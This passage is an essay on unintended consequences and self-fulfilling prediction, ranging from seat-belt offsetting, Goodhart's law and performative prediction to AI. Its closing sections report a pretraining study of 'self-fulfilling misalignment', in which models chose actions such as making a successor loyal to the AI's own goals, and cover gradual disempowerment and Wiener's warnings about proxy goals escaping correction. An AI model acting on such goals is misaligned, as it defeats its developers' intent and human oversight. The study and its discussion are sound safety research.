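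The offset can be larger in other settings. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers offset the whole benefit. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that American stock car drivers had more accidents as their cars became safer but suffered fewer injuries overall. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 did not change the number of driver casualties. Racing drivers earn their living by going fast, so we should expect them to turn more of their extra safety into speed than commuters would.

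Peltzman told Chicago Booth Review, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that the 1975 study was "a primitive piece of work" and that an undergraduate who submitted it today would have to redo it. He maintained that critics accept the theory and dispute only the size of the offset in particular cases. This is roughly true of cars but less true of medicine, where people have often worried that protection against sexually transmitted disease would encourage unprotected sex. King's College London's *Existing evidence suggests face coverings do not lead to false sense* reports that systematic reviews do not support this worry. People vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, had lower rates of sexually transmitted infection, which suggests they took fewer risks.

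### Mild preferences and divided neighbourhoods

Peltzman's drivers respond to a rule, but people also respond to one another, which can produce a result that none of them would have chosen. In 1971 the American economist Thomas Schelling demonstrated this using two kinds of coins on a chequerboard. Each coin represents a household, which moves to an empty square if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind.

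Suppose a household on a board has eight neighbours and is content to be in the minority, as long as at least three of them are like itself. A household with only two similar neighbours moves to an empty square where it will have more. Each similar neighbour it leaves behind now has one fewer, and any that had exactly three will move as well. The first household also takes a square in its new area that a household of the other kind might have filled. The moves continue until nearly everyone is content, and by then the board has separated into large blocks of similar households. In a version of the model that comes with NetLogo, a program for teaching simulation, households that want at least 30 per cent of their neighbours to be similar end up with about 70 per cent on average.

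If a city bans landlords from discriminating, its neighbourhoods might therefore stay divided, even if every household would be happy on a mixed street. The ban would have removed one cause of the division but left another in place. It would not have backfired, because it did not cause the division.

Real cities show some evidence of this chain reaction. The economists David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein studied American census data from 1970 to 2000 and found that most cities had a threshold, usually between 5 and 20 per cent minority residents, above which a neighbourhood lost white residents much faster. But people who leave at that point are much less tolerant than Schelling's households. American governments and mortgage lenders also deliberately kept black families out of white areas for decades, so much of the segregation was intended. Schelling's model shows only that segregation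 could have arisen without a plan, just as Menger's account shows only that money could have.

### Rules and measures that replace the goal

In 1940 Merton described another way a sensible arrangement can go wrong, which he called the displacement of goals. A large organisation needs its officials to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and promotes those who do. The officials come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even when doing so defeats the rules' purpose.

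Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had applied for American citizenship. Balchen flew for Admiral Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica, which travelled on a ship under the American flag. Officials refused his application because he had not lived continuously in the United States for five years. The rule was presumably meant to check that applicants were attached to the country, but it excluded Balchen because he had left to serve it.

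Rewards can have the same effect as rules. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), by the management scholar Steven Kerr, collects cases where organisations reward one thing while hoping for another. Universities hope for good teaching but promote people for their publications. Orphanages are supposed to place children in homes, but Kerr noted that their budgets and staff often depended on how many children they kept, which gave directors a reason to make adoption difficult. This can happen even when people understand the goal, since a lecturer may know that teaching matters and still spend the weekend on an article.

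In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the test.

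Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a more general claim in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. He was thinking of the relationship between interest rates and the money supply, which was fairly stable until governments tried to use it to steer the economy. Such a relationship can break down even if banks and borrowers respond sensibly to the new policy and nobody cheats. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The law also applies when engineers train an AI model on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal that matters.

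The best-documented example is a bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi. The historian Michael Vann found the episode in the colonial records, and Made in China Journal's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* covers his research. In 1902 the French colonial government was trying to prevent bubonic plague, which rats and their fleas spread. Hunters killed large numbers of rats at first, including 20,112 on 21 June alone, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*. The government also offered the public one cent for each dead rat and accepted a tail as proof. Officials then began to see live rats without tails, because some catchers were cutting off the tail and releasing the rat to breed. Others smuggled rats into the city or farmed them.

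Before the bounty, a severed tail was very good evidence of a dead rat, because no one had any other reason to cut one off. The bounty gave people a reason to take tails without killing the rats, so tails became less reliable evidence, as Goodhart's law would predict. It is less clear whether the policy had a perverse effect, because the records are incomplete and nobody counted the remaining rats. Hanoi may have ended up with more rats than before or somewhat fewer. Culture Trip's *The Story Behind Hanoi's Rat Massacre of 1902* mentions a plague outbreak in 1906 that killed at least 263 people, but an outbreak four years later is weak evidence about the bounty.

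A more popular story is set in Delhi. The British supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and when the government cancelled the bounty the breeders released their snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than ever. The German economist Horst Siebert named a 2001 book after the story, and economists now call any such result a "cobra effect". But The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the story apocryphal, and Friends of Snakes' *Cobra effect* concludes that it "almost certainly never happened". The Hanoi story has good evidence of fraud but no clear reversal. The Delhi story, with its clear reversal, became more famous despite having almost no evidence behind it, so we should be cautious about judging from well-known examples how often policies backfire.

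### Efficiency and the demand for coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines and furnaces would not make Britain's coal last longer. A more efficient furnace makes iron with less coal, so iron becomes cheaper and people buy more of it. If they buy enough, total coal use rises.

Whether greater fuel efficiency raises or lowers total fuel consumption depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people's use of something responds to its price. At an elasticity of 0.6, a 1 per cent fall in price increases use by about 0.6 per cent. Suppose an invention halves the fuel needed for each use, and fuel is the only cost, so the cost per use also halves. The number of uses is then multiplied by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity. Because each use burns half as much fuel, total fuel consumption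 is multiplied by half that amount.

| Price elasticity | Number of uses (before = 1) | Total fuel (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.52 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 1.23 |

At an elasticity of 0.6, consumption falls by 24 per cent instead of the 50 per cent an engineer might have predicted, so the rebound effect has cancelled about half of the saving. At 1.3, consumption rises by 23 per cent, and the improvement has backfired if the goal was to save fuel. Consumption rises whenever the elasticity is above 1.

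The table overstates the usual rebound because fuel is rarely the only cost. If fuel is half the cost of each use, halving the fuel needed makes each use only 25 per cent cheaper. Total fuel consumption then falls to about 73 per cent of its former level, even at an elasticity of 1.3.

Jevons's most striking figures came from Scottish ironworks. Between 1830 and 1863, the coal needed for a ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds, while the industry's total coal consumption grew tenfold, so iron output grew about thirtyfold. For efficiency alone to have caused this, the price elasticity of demand for iron would have to be about 3, even if coal were the whole cost of iron. Much more likely, demand was growing anyway, since Britain was building railways and iron ships. By Merton's definition, only the coal that would have stayed in the ground without the better furnaces counts as a consequence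 of them, and that amount can't be calculated from Jevons's figures.

Modern estimates are lower. In 2009, Steve Sorrell and colleagues reviewed studies of households in rich countries and concluded that the direct rebound for driving, heating and cooling was probably under 30 per cent. This leaves out indirect effects, as when someone spends the money saved on petrol on a flight. In a 2021 review, Paul Brockway and colleagues suggested that the rebound across a whole economy may exceed half of the expected saving, though such estimates depend heavily on the model. Even a rebound of that size would leave some of the saving intact. The extra use also benefits the people who pay for it. A family that insulates its house and then turns up the heating saves less gas than expected, but has a warmer home.

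### Do interventions usually backfire?

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that opponents of reform had been exaggerating these dangers for two hundred years. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he examined arguments against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state, and found the same three again and again. According to the perversity argument, a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, as when critics of poor relief said it would create more poor people. According to the futility argument, it will change nothing. According to the jeopardy argument, the reform may work but will endanger something more valuable, as when opponents of extending the vote said it would destroy individual liberty.

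Hirschman did not deny that each of these sometimes happens. But he pointed out that the first two, perversity and futility, are hard to reconcile, because one assumes that society reacts violently to every reform and the other that no reform can change it. A partial offset doesn't support either claim. If careless driving cancels a third of the benefit of seat belts, the law still provides the other two-thirds.

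To find out how often interventions backfire, we need a list of interventions drawn up without knowing the results. Criminology comes closest to having one. Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, examined 15 systematic reviews of programmes aimed at individuals, from parent training to drug courts. The reviews covered 574 studies, each with a comparison group, and reported 645 effects on crime. Of these, 232 were desirable, 391 were not statistically significant, and 22 (3.4 per cent) were harmful.

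Even 22 may be too many, because by the usual statistical standard about one in forty programmes that do nothing will look significantly harmful by chance. If most of the 391 programmes without a significant effect really did nothing, we would expect about ten such results. Welsh and Rocque also caution that 10 of the 22 studies reported good or neutral results on other outcomes.

The figure may also be too low. Fifteen of the 22 harmful results were in unpublished reports, which are easy to miss. The sample also left out the best-known harmful programme, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, in which boys who received years of counselling fared worse as adults than similar boys who did not. And a study without a significant result may have been too small to detect harm. Scared Straight programmes, for example, took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime. Two of the seven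 studies found significant harm and five found no significant effect. But when Anthony Petrosino and colleagues pooled the experiments, they found the visits raised the odds of offending by more than half.

The figures also cover only effects on crime, not other side effects. Still, the most common failure by far was having no detectable effect, which is better evidence for futility than for perversity.

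*Crime place policy and politics* (2024), which examines 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places, reports that most of these measures reduced crime by a modest to moderate amount and did not push much of it into nearby areas. This is evidence against a version of the futility argument that critics of policing often make, that if officers patrol one street, criminals will move to the next.

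Another reason for Hirschman's optimism was that governments make policy repeatedly and in small steps, so they have a good chance of noticing a perverse effect and correcting it. Something like this happened in Hanoi, where the government abolished the bounty soon after the tailless rats appeared.

De Zwart replied that a government may notice a harm and still permit it, as China's did with the surplus of boys. Scared Straight prison visits also continued despite evidence of harm, though many of the people running the programmes probably never believed it. The Michigan Department of Corrections found harm in an experiment in 1967, but did not publish the result in a journal. In 1978 a documentary about a prison in New Jersey made the idea famous and won an Academy Award. An experiment on the New Jersey programme, published in 1982, also found harm, yet in 2011 an American television channel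 began a new series about such visits.

The French officials were paying for the tails themselves and could see the rats. A prison that runs a Scared Straight programme sees frightened teenagers who promise to behave. It won't learn that they went on to commit more crimes than teenagers who did not take part unless someone follows up both groups.

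## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

Public prediction is last on Merton's list of reasons why results surprise people, and he thought the problem was unique to human affairs. Astronomers can announce the return of Halley's comet without affecting its orbit. Karl Marx predicted that under capitalism wealth would collect in fewer and fewer hands while workers grew poorer. According to Merton, socialists spread this forecast so widely that workers organised, and their unions slowed or prevented their impoverishment. A forecast that leads people to act in ways that make it false is called a self-defeating prophecy.

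It is hard to say how much Marx's forecast contributed to its own failure. British workers had formed unions before Marx published anything, and wages would probably have risen somewhat anyway as factories became more productive. When a prediction fails, it may have changed the outcome or may simply have been wrong.

### The run on a sound bank

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes the opposite case with an invented bank, the Last National. In 1932 the bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. No bank can pay all its depositors at once, because it has lent out most of their money. The queue frightens more depositors into joining it, and the bank fails.

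Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that causes behaviour which makes it true. In a bank run, the belief that the bank will fail is false only in the sense that the bank would have survived if nobody had believed it. A depositor who joins the queue late is right to expect the bank to fail. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because whoever started the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof.

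Merton applied this idea to race. White union members in the United States excluded Black workers on the grounds that they broke strikes. With few other jobs open to them, many Black workers accepted work from employers whose staff were on strike, which the union members took as confirmation. Merton reasoned that if exclusion was the cause, the strikebreaking would stop once unions admitted Black workers, and he reported that it had almost disappeared in the industries where they had. This evidence tests his explanation but isn't conclusive, because unions may have been readier to admit Black workers where strikebreaking was already rare.

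He doubted that education alone would break such a circle. Even a depositor who knows the rumour about the bank is false should withdraw if everyone else is about to. The United States largely ended bank runs in 1933 by insuring deposits. Ordinary depositors would get their money back even if the bank failed, so they had little reason to queue.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists several later names for the idea, including Popper's "Oedipus effect", named after the Greek king whose parents brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it.

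### Can a public forecast come true?

Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that valid public forecasts of the economy were impossible. If a forecast had enough authority, businesses would act on it and change the outcome. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If a forecaster announces that Holmes will travel to Dover, Moriarty will wait there, so Holmes will get off at an earlier station. If the forecaster names the earlier station, Holmes will stay on to Dover.

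In 1954, two papers answered Morgenstern's argument, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani about prices and one by Herbert Simon about elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of their proof. Let *p* be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and R(*p*) the share the candidate gets after voters react to it. The forecast comes true if R(*p*) = *p*.

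If the forecast is 0, the result can't be lower, because nobody can win a negative share of the vote. If the forecast is 1, the result can't be higher. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the result starts at or above it and ends at or below it. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, the two must be equal somewhere along the way. Mathematicians call that value a fixed point. This argument doesn't apply to Holmes, because he has only two stations to choose from and a small change in what Moriarty expects can make him switch.

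The proof guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster still has to find it. Suppose a town has a bridge and a tunnel, and each morning a traffic app publishes the share of drivers it expects on the bridge, *p*. Drivers avoid whichever route is forecast to be busy. If they react mildly, the share who actually take the bridge, R(*p*), might be 0.9 − 0.6*p*, so that 90 per cent take it when the forecast is zero. If they react strongly, R(*p*) might be 1.1 − 1.2*p*, as long as this stays between 0 and 1. Each day's forecast is the share that used the bridge the day before.

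| Day | Forecast with a mild reaction | Forecast with a strong reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.465 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.541 |
| Fixed point | 0.5625 | 0.5 |

With the mild reaction, each miss is 0.6 times the size of the last one, and the forecasts settle at 0.5625. With the strong reaction, each miss is 1.2 times the size of the last, so even a forecast that starts close to 0.5 moves away from it. Eventually everyone takes the bridge one day and nobody does the next. The app could still settle at 0.5 if it used a more cautious method, averaging yesterday's forecast with yesterday's result. Starting from 0.9, its next three forecasts would be 0.46, 0.504 and 0.4996.

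A forecaster who knew R could work out the correct forecast directly. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that this requires knowing how people form their expectations, including how far they will believe the forecast. He also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. With trackers, more than one forecast can be correct. If depositors trust a forecaster who says that nobody will withdraw, nobody does, and if the forecaster says that everyone will, everyone does. A correct forecast is then evidence that people trust the forecaster, but not that the forecaster understands banks.

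In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Voters like those Simon described can now watch prediction markets, where people bet on elections and the price serves as a public forecast. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how a rising price could help a candidate, by attracting donors and press coverage, or hurt one whose supporters decide the race is won and stay home. Nobody has yet measured either effect separately from the news that moves the price. To do so, researchers would need something that shifted the price for reasons unrelated to the election.

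### Models that change their own data

Standard machine learning theory assumes that a model does not affect the data it is later used on. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption and called the resulting problem performative prediction. Their main tool is the distribution map, which assigns to each possible model the data that would arise if people used that model. These data include both the model's inputs and the outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of customers who rearrange their finances to get a better credit score.

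Suppose a bank forecasts a single default rate, *p*, for all its borrowers, and charges more interest when *p* is higher. Higher payments push some borrowers into default, so the actual rate is 0.1 + 0.5*p*. If the bank starts with a forecast of 0 and retrains its model on each year's results, its next forecasts are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and they eventually settle at 0.2. One borrower in five then defaults, as forecast. This model is performatively stable, which means that no other forecast would better fit the data this one produces.

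A stable model may not have the smallest error. Error here is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0. The stable forecast has an error of 0.16. If the bank forecast 0 and charged the lowest rate, only 10 per cent of borrowers would default and the error would be 0.10. A forecast of 0 is too low, but its error is smaller because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone repays. A model is called performatively optimal if it has the smallest possible error on the data that result from its own use.

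The bank can't learn this from its records. A fifth of its present borrowers default, so a forecast of 0 has an error of 0.20 among them and looks like a mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish two ways to reduce error. Learning means fitting the data as they are, and steering means changing the data to make them easier to predict. When the bank moves its forecast from 0.2 to 0, the poorer fit adds 0.04 to its error, but steering removes 0.10. The borrowers also benefit, though only because of the numbers in this example. A video service could also reduce its error by narrowing its viewers' tastes. How far a company can steer people depends on how easily they can leave, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat steering as a question of market power.

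Perdomo and colleagues proved when repeated retraining will settle down. Their condition uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes by one unit.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its lowest point.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change by one unit.

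Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. Suppose the current model is a distance *d* from the stable one. Its data then differ from the stable model's data by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε*d*. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, this moves its lowest point by at most βε*d*/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance by at most βε/γ, so the distance shrinks toward zero if that factor is below 1.

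For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the threshold is 1. The bank's sensitivity is 0.5 and the mild drivers' is 0.6. The strong drivers' sensitivity is 1.2, which is why the forecasts in their case never settled. The theorem is more useful for understanding the problem than for certifying a particular system, because organisations rarely know how sensitive people will be to a new model, and the loss of a large neural network does not have the required shape.

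### An accurate forecast can be the worst one available

People's reactions to forecasts also often change abruptly. For example, a school may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cut-off, so a tiny change in the forecast can determine whether a pupil gets that help. Neither the 1954 proof nor the theorem about retraining applies in such cases.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate forecasts can be found even when a forecast changes the outcome, and with about as much data as ordinary prediction requires. "Accurate" here means calibrated, so that about 30 per cent of the cases given a 30 per cent forecast come true. The forecaster achieves this by choosing at random between several rules. Suppose the forecaster announces either slightly less or slightly more than a 50 per cent chance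 that Holmes will go to Dover, each half the time. Holmes goes to Dover only when the forecast is below 50 per cent, so he goes about half the time. The proof does not cover forecasts that lead people to change the information they supply.

However, Perdomo also showed how inaccurate such a forecast can be. Suppose that when the forecast is *p*, the event's probability becomes *p* + 0.01 if *p* is 0.5 or less, and *p* − 0.01 if *p* is higher. No single forecast then equals the probability it produces. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is calibrated, but has a squared error of about 0.25, the highest that any forecast could have here. A forecaster who always announced 0 would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would happen 1 per cent of the time.

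Always announcing 1 would give the same error of 0.01, because the event would then happen 99 per cent of the time. If the event is a pupil dropping out of school, the two forecasts are equally accurate but lead to very different outcomes for the pupils. So accuracy alone cannot determine which forecast to publish, and somebody has to decide which outcome they want.

### How an accurate model can harm patients

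van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, apply a similar point to medicine. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, on the theory that for them the side effects are worth it. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients.

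Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 per cent of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40 per cent of them survive for six months with radiotherapy but only 20 per cent without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model has correctly learned survival rates of 60 and 40 per cent. Once doctors use the model and stop giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, survival among those patients falls from 40 per cent to 20.

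A common test of such a model measures how often it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Here the score *rises* from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. The model forecasts how long patients will live under the old policy, but doctors need to know how much difference the treatment makes.

The score can also fall when a model helps patients. If doctors give a preventive drug to people the model identifies as at high risk of a heart attack, and the drug works, fewer of those people have heart attacks and the forecasts look less accurate. A hospital that monitored only this score could keep the harmful model and withdraw the helpful one.

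A calibration check would have exposed the radiotherapy problem, since the model predicted 40 per cent survival and only 20 per cent of patients survived. The usual remedy is to retrain the model, but the new model would correctly predict 20 per cent, and the hospital would go on withholding a treatment that works. The harmful policy would then be stable in Perdomo's sense. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, and so was useless for deciding on treatment.

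Their proofs cover only a simple situation, in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They do not document a hospital where this happened, although doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The safest check is a trial that compares how patients fare with and without the model.

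People can also make a model look more accurate by adapting to it. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants made the same choice in five rounds and learned after each one what an AI had predicted. The rule behind the predictions never changed, but their accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because the participants changed their behaviour.

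### Should anyone look for an equilibrium?

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), De Unánue and Sobrino draw on fifteen years of applied work in government to argue that research on performative prediction treats a permanent condition as a technical problem. A model changes an agency's decisions, the decisions change the people it deals with, and the next model learns from the result. Staff, budgets and rules change as well, so which model is best keeps changing. They recommend continuous attention by the institution, and they would judge a model by whether its effects are better than those of current practice. In one of their examples, researchers compared a system to reduce the number of people in jail awaiting trial with the rule that court services already used.

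Sometimes people make a prediction so that they can prevent what it predicts. Police departments have used models to predict which officers are likely to be involved in serious incidents, so that supervisors can step in. If the supervisors prevent those incidents, many of the predictions will turn out to be wrong.

This is a fair criticism of the simplest theory, which assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however often anyone uses it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge this simplification and point to work that relaxes it. But the two views conflict less than De Unánue and Sobrino suggest. We know partly from the mathematics that a stable model may be a bad one, which is a strong reason to keep checking its effects. An agency that retrains its model every year also needs some idea of whether its forecasts will settle or swing back and forth like the traffic on the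 bridge.

### Stories about badly behaved AI

So far, the predictions have affected how people behave, but predictions about AI could also affect how AI behaves. Language models are programs that learn to write by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Some of that text is about AI, including novels in which machines turn on their makers and research papers warning that real systems might deceive people. Researchers have worried that a model could learn from such writing how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. "Misaligned" means roughly that a system acts against what its developers intend.

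Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9 per cent of the main training text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

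The researchers then gave the models thousands of questions, each a short scenario with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The researchers had written artificial documents about situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but none for the questions drawn from textbooks.

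| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 to 9 per cent on the article questions might mostly reflect how closely the added documents matched those questions. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent on the textbook questions makes that less likely. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because adding more of them did not change the results on the textbook questions.

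Companies train language models further before releasing them, so Tice and colleagues put all four versions through the same additional training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version originally trained on examples of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary version. But the version originally trained on examples of badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, which does not fit a simple account in which bad examples produce bad models. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct.

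These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The researchers could also afford only one training run for each version. Still, the results give little reason to stop writing about the dangers of AI. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it.

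The comparison with Merton's bank is also loose. The bank's depositors acted on a belief about what would happen, but a language model learns patterns from text whether or not the text is a forecast. A true report of an AI system deceiving someone could have the same effect on the model as a novel about such deception.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

People may also act on warnings about AI, as Marx's readers acted on his predictions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that recent forecasts of gradual catastrophe leave out this response. He criticizes, among others, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, a process in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over their roles in the economy, culture and government. He objects that feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse, with citizens watching their own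 decline and hardly resisting.

Jedlička thinks this is historically implausible. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for limits on the use of AI, and other people have held hunger strikes against its development. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval even if the technology never arrives.

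Jedlička's examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and he concedes that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Revolt would also be harder in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because AI strengthens the security forces that would put it down. Workers can win concessions by striking while employers still need them, so a warning is more likely to prevent what it predicts if people act on it early.

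People may also respond to a warning in a way that makes it come true. In one of Merton's examples, two nations believe war is inevitable, arm themselves against each other and so help to start it. A government told that powerful AI is dangerous and cannot be stopped might decide to build it before its rivals do.

If the predicted harm never comes, people will disagree about whether the warnings worked or were mistaken. They still disagree about the year 2000, when many computers that stored only the last two digits of the year were expected to fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Countries that had spent much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. But many of those countries relied less on computers and used software that someone else had already fixed.

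## Whose purpose is at stake when a machine acts?

In 1947 Merton turned from public policy to machinery in his essay *The Machine, the Worker, and the Engineer*. According to the summary in Talking About Organizations' *Sociology of Science*, managers regarded technical advance as a "self-evident good" and did not consider how it would affect workers' motivation, satisfaction or chances of promotion. Engineers built what managers asked for or what they themselves found interesting. In Merton's view, they had learned to think that their responsibility ended with the technical job.

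A few years later, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth described a case of this kind in British coal mines. Miners had worked in small groups that did the whole job of mining the coal. New machinery let managers split the job among three shifts, each doing one stage. The managers expected more coal, but the change broke up the groups and output was disappointing.

The managers wanted cheaper coal, the engineers wanted a conveyor that ran, and the miners wanted to keep workmates they trusted. All of these purposes belonged to people, since the conveyor had none of its own.

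### Wiener's learning machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that learning machines would make this question harder to avoid. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His counterexample was a program at IBM that played draughts.

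A simple draughts program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, with a fixed weight for each. A learning program also reviewed finished games and adjusted its weights toward those that had led to wins. Its programmer chose the factors but not the final weights. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the program could beat the programmer.

Wiener accepted that people could in principle understand anything such a machine does, but working it out might take them longer than the machine takes to finish. Their criticism would then arrive too late to be useful. Even an owner with the power to stop the machine might not know when to stop it. Wiener compared the owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense the position of his limbs.

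In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automatic bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. By the time he finds out that he should have stopped six months earlier, he has a huge stock of bottles he can't sell and may be bankrupt. His mistake was to program the factory to maximize production when he wanted sales. The example doesn't depend on the machine being able to learn, or even on much speed. A human manager paid by the bottle might do the same damage, although he would probably warn the owner that the warehouse was full.

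Wiener's other main example is more troubling because nobody could correct the mistake by experience. A machine can't learn to fight nuclear wars by fighting real ones, since the number it would need would probably kill everyone. It would have to practise on a war game with invented rules for victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under the rules but sacrifice the country. Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we must be sure its purpose is what we really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

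He also compared intelligent machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but a cleverer slave obeys less reliably. This argument is weaker than the other two because it assumes that a machine, like a slave, would have interests that conflict with its master's, and the bottle factory causes trouble without having any interests of its own.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer and programmer who had lost to the draughts program, thought Wiener was wrong. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage of the reply he published in *Science* four months later. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions", which the machine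 derives from the programmer's by rules the programmer has specified.

Samuel was right that there is no magic involved. The program, the data and perhaps some random numbers fully determine a modern AI model's output. But the data include more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the people who supplied it may not have intended the output or been able to predict it. Samuel wrote the rule for adjusting his program's weights, yet the program beat him using the weights that rule produced, and it did not malfunction. A trained system can likewise do something its makers hate while every part of it works as designed.

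Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions has lasted better. A draughts program captures pieces because this helps it win, and we can explain that without supposing it is greedy. Much of what AI agents do can be explained in the same way. However, Samuel also held that a machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed, which is no longer true. A person now gives an agent a task, and the agent works out the steps using methods it acquired in training. No engineer wrote those methods, and engineers still can't work out most of them from the model's parameters. The steps can therefore include things the person would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

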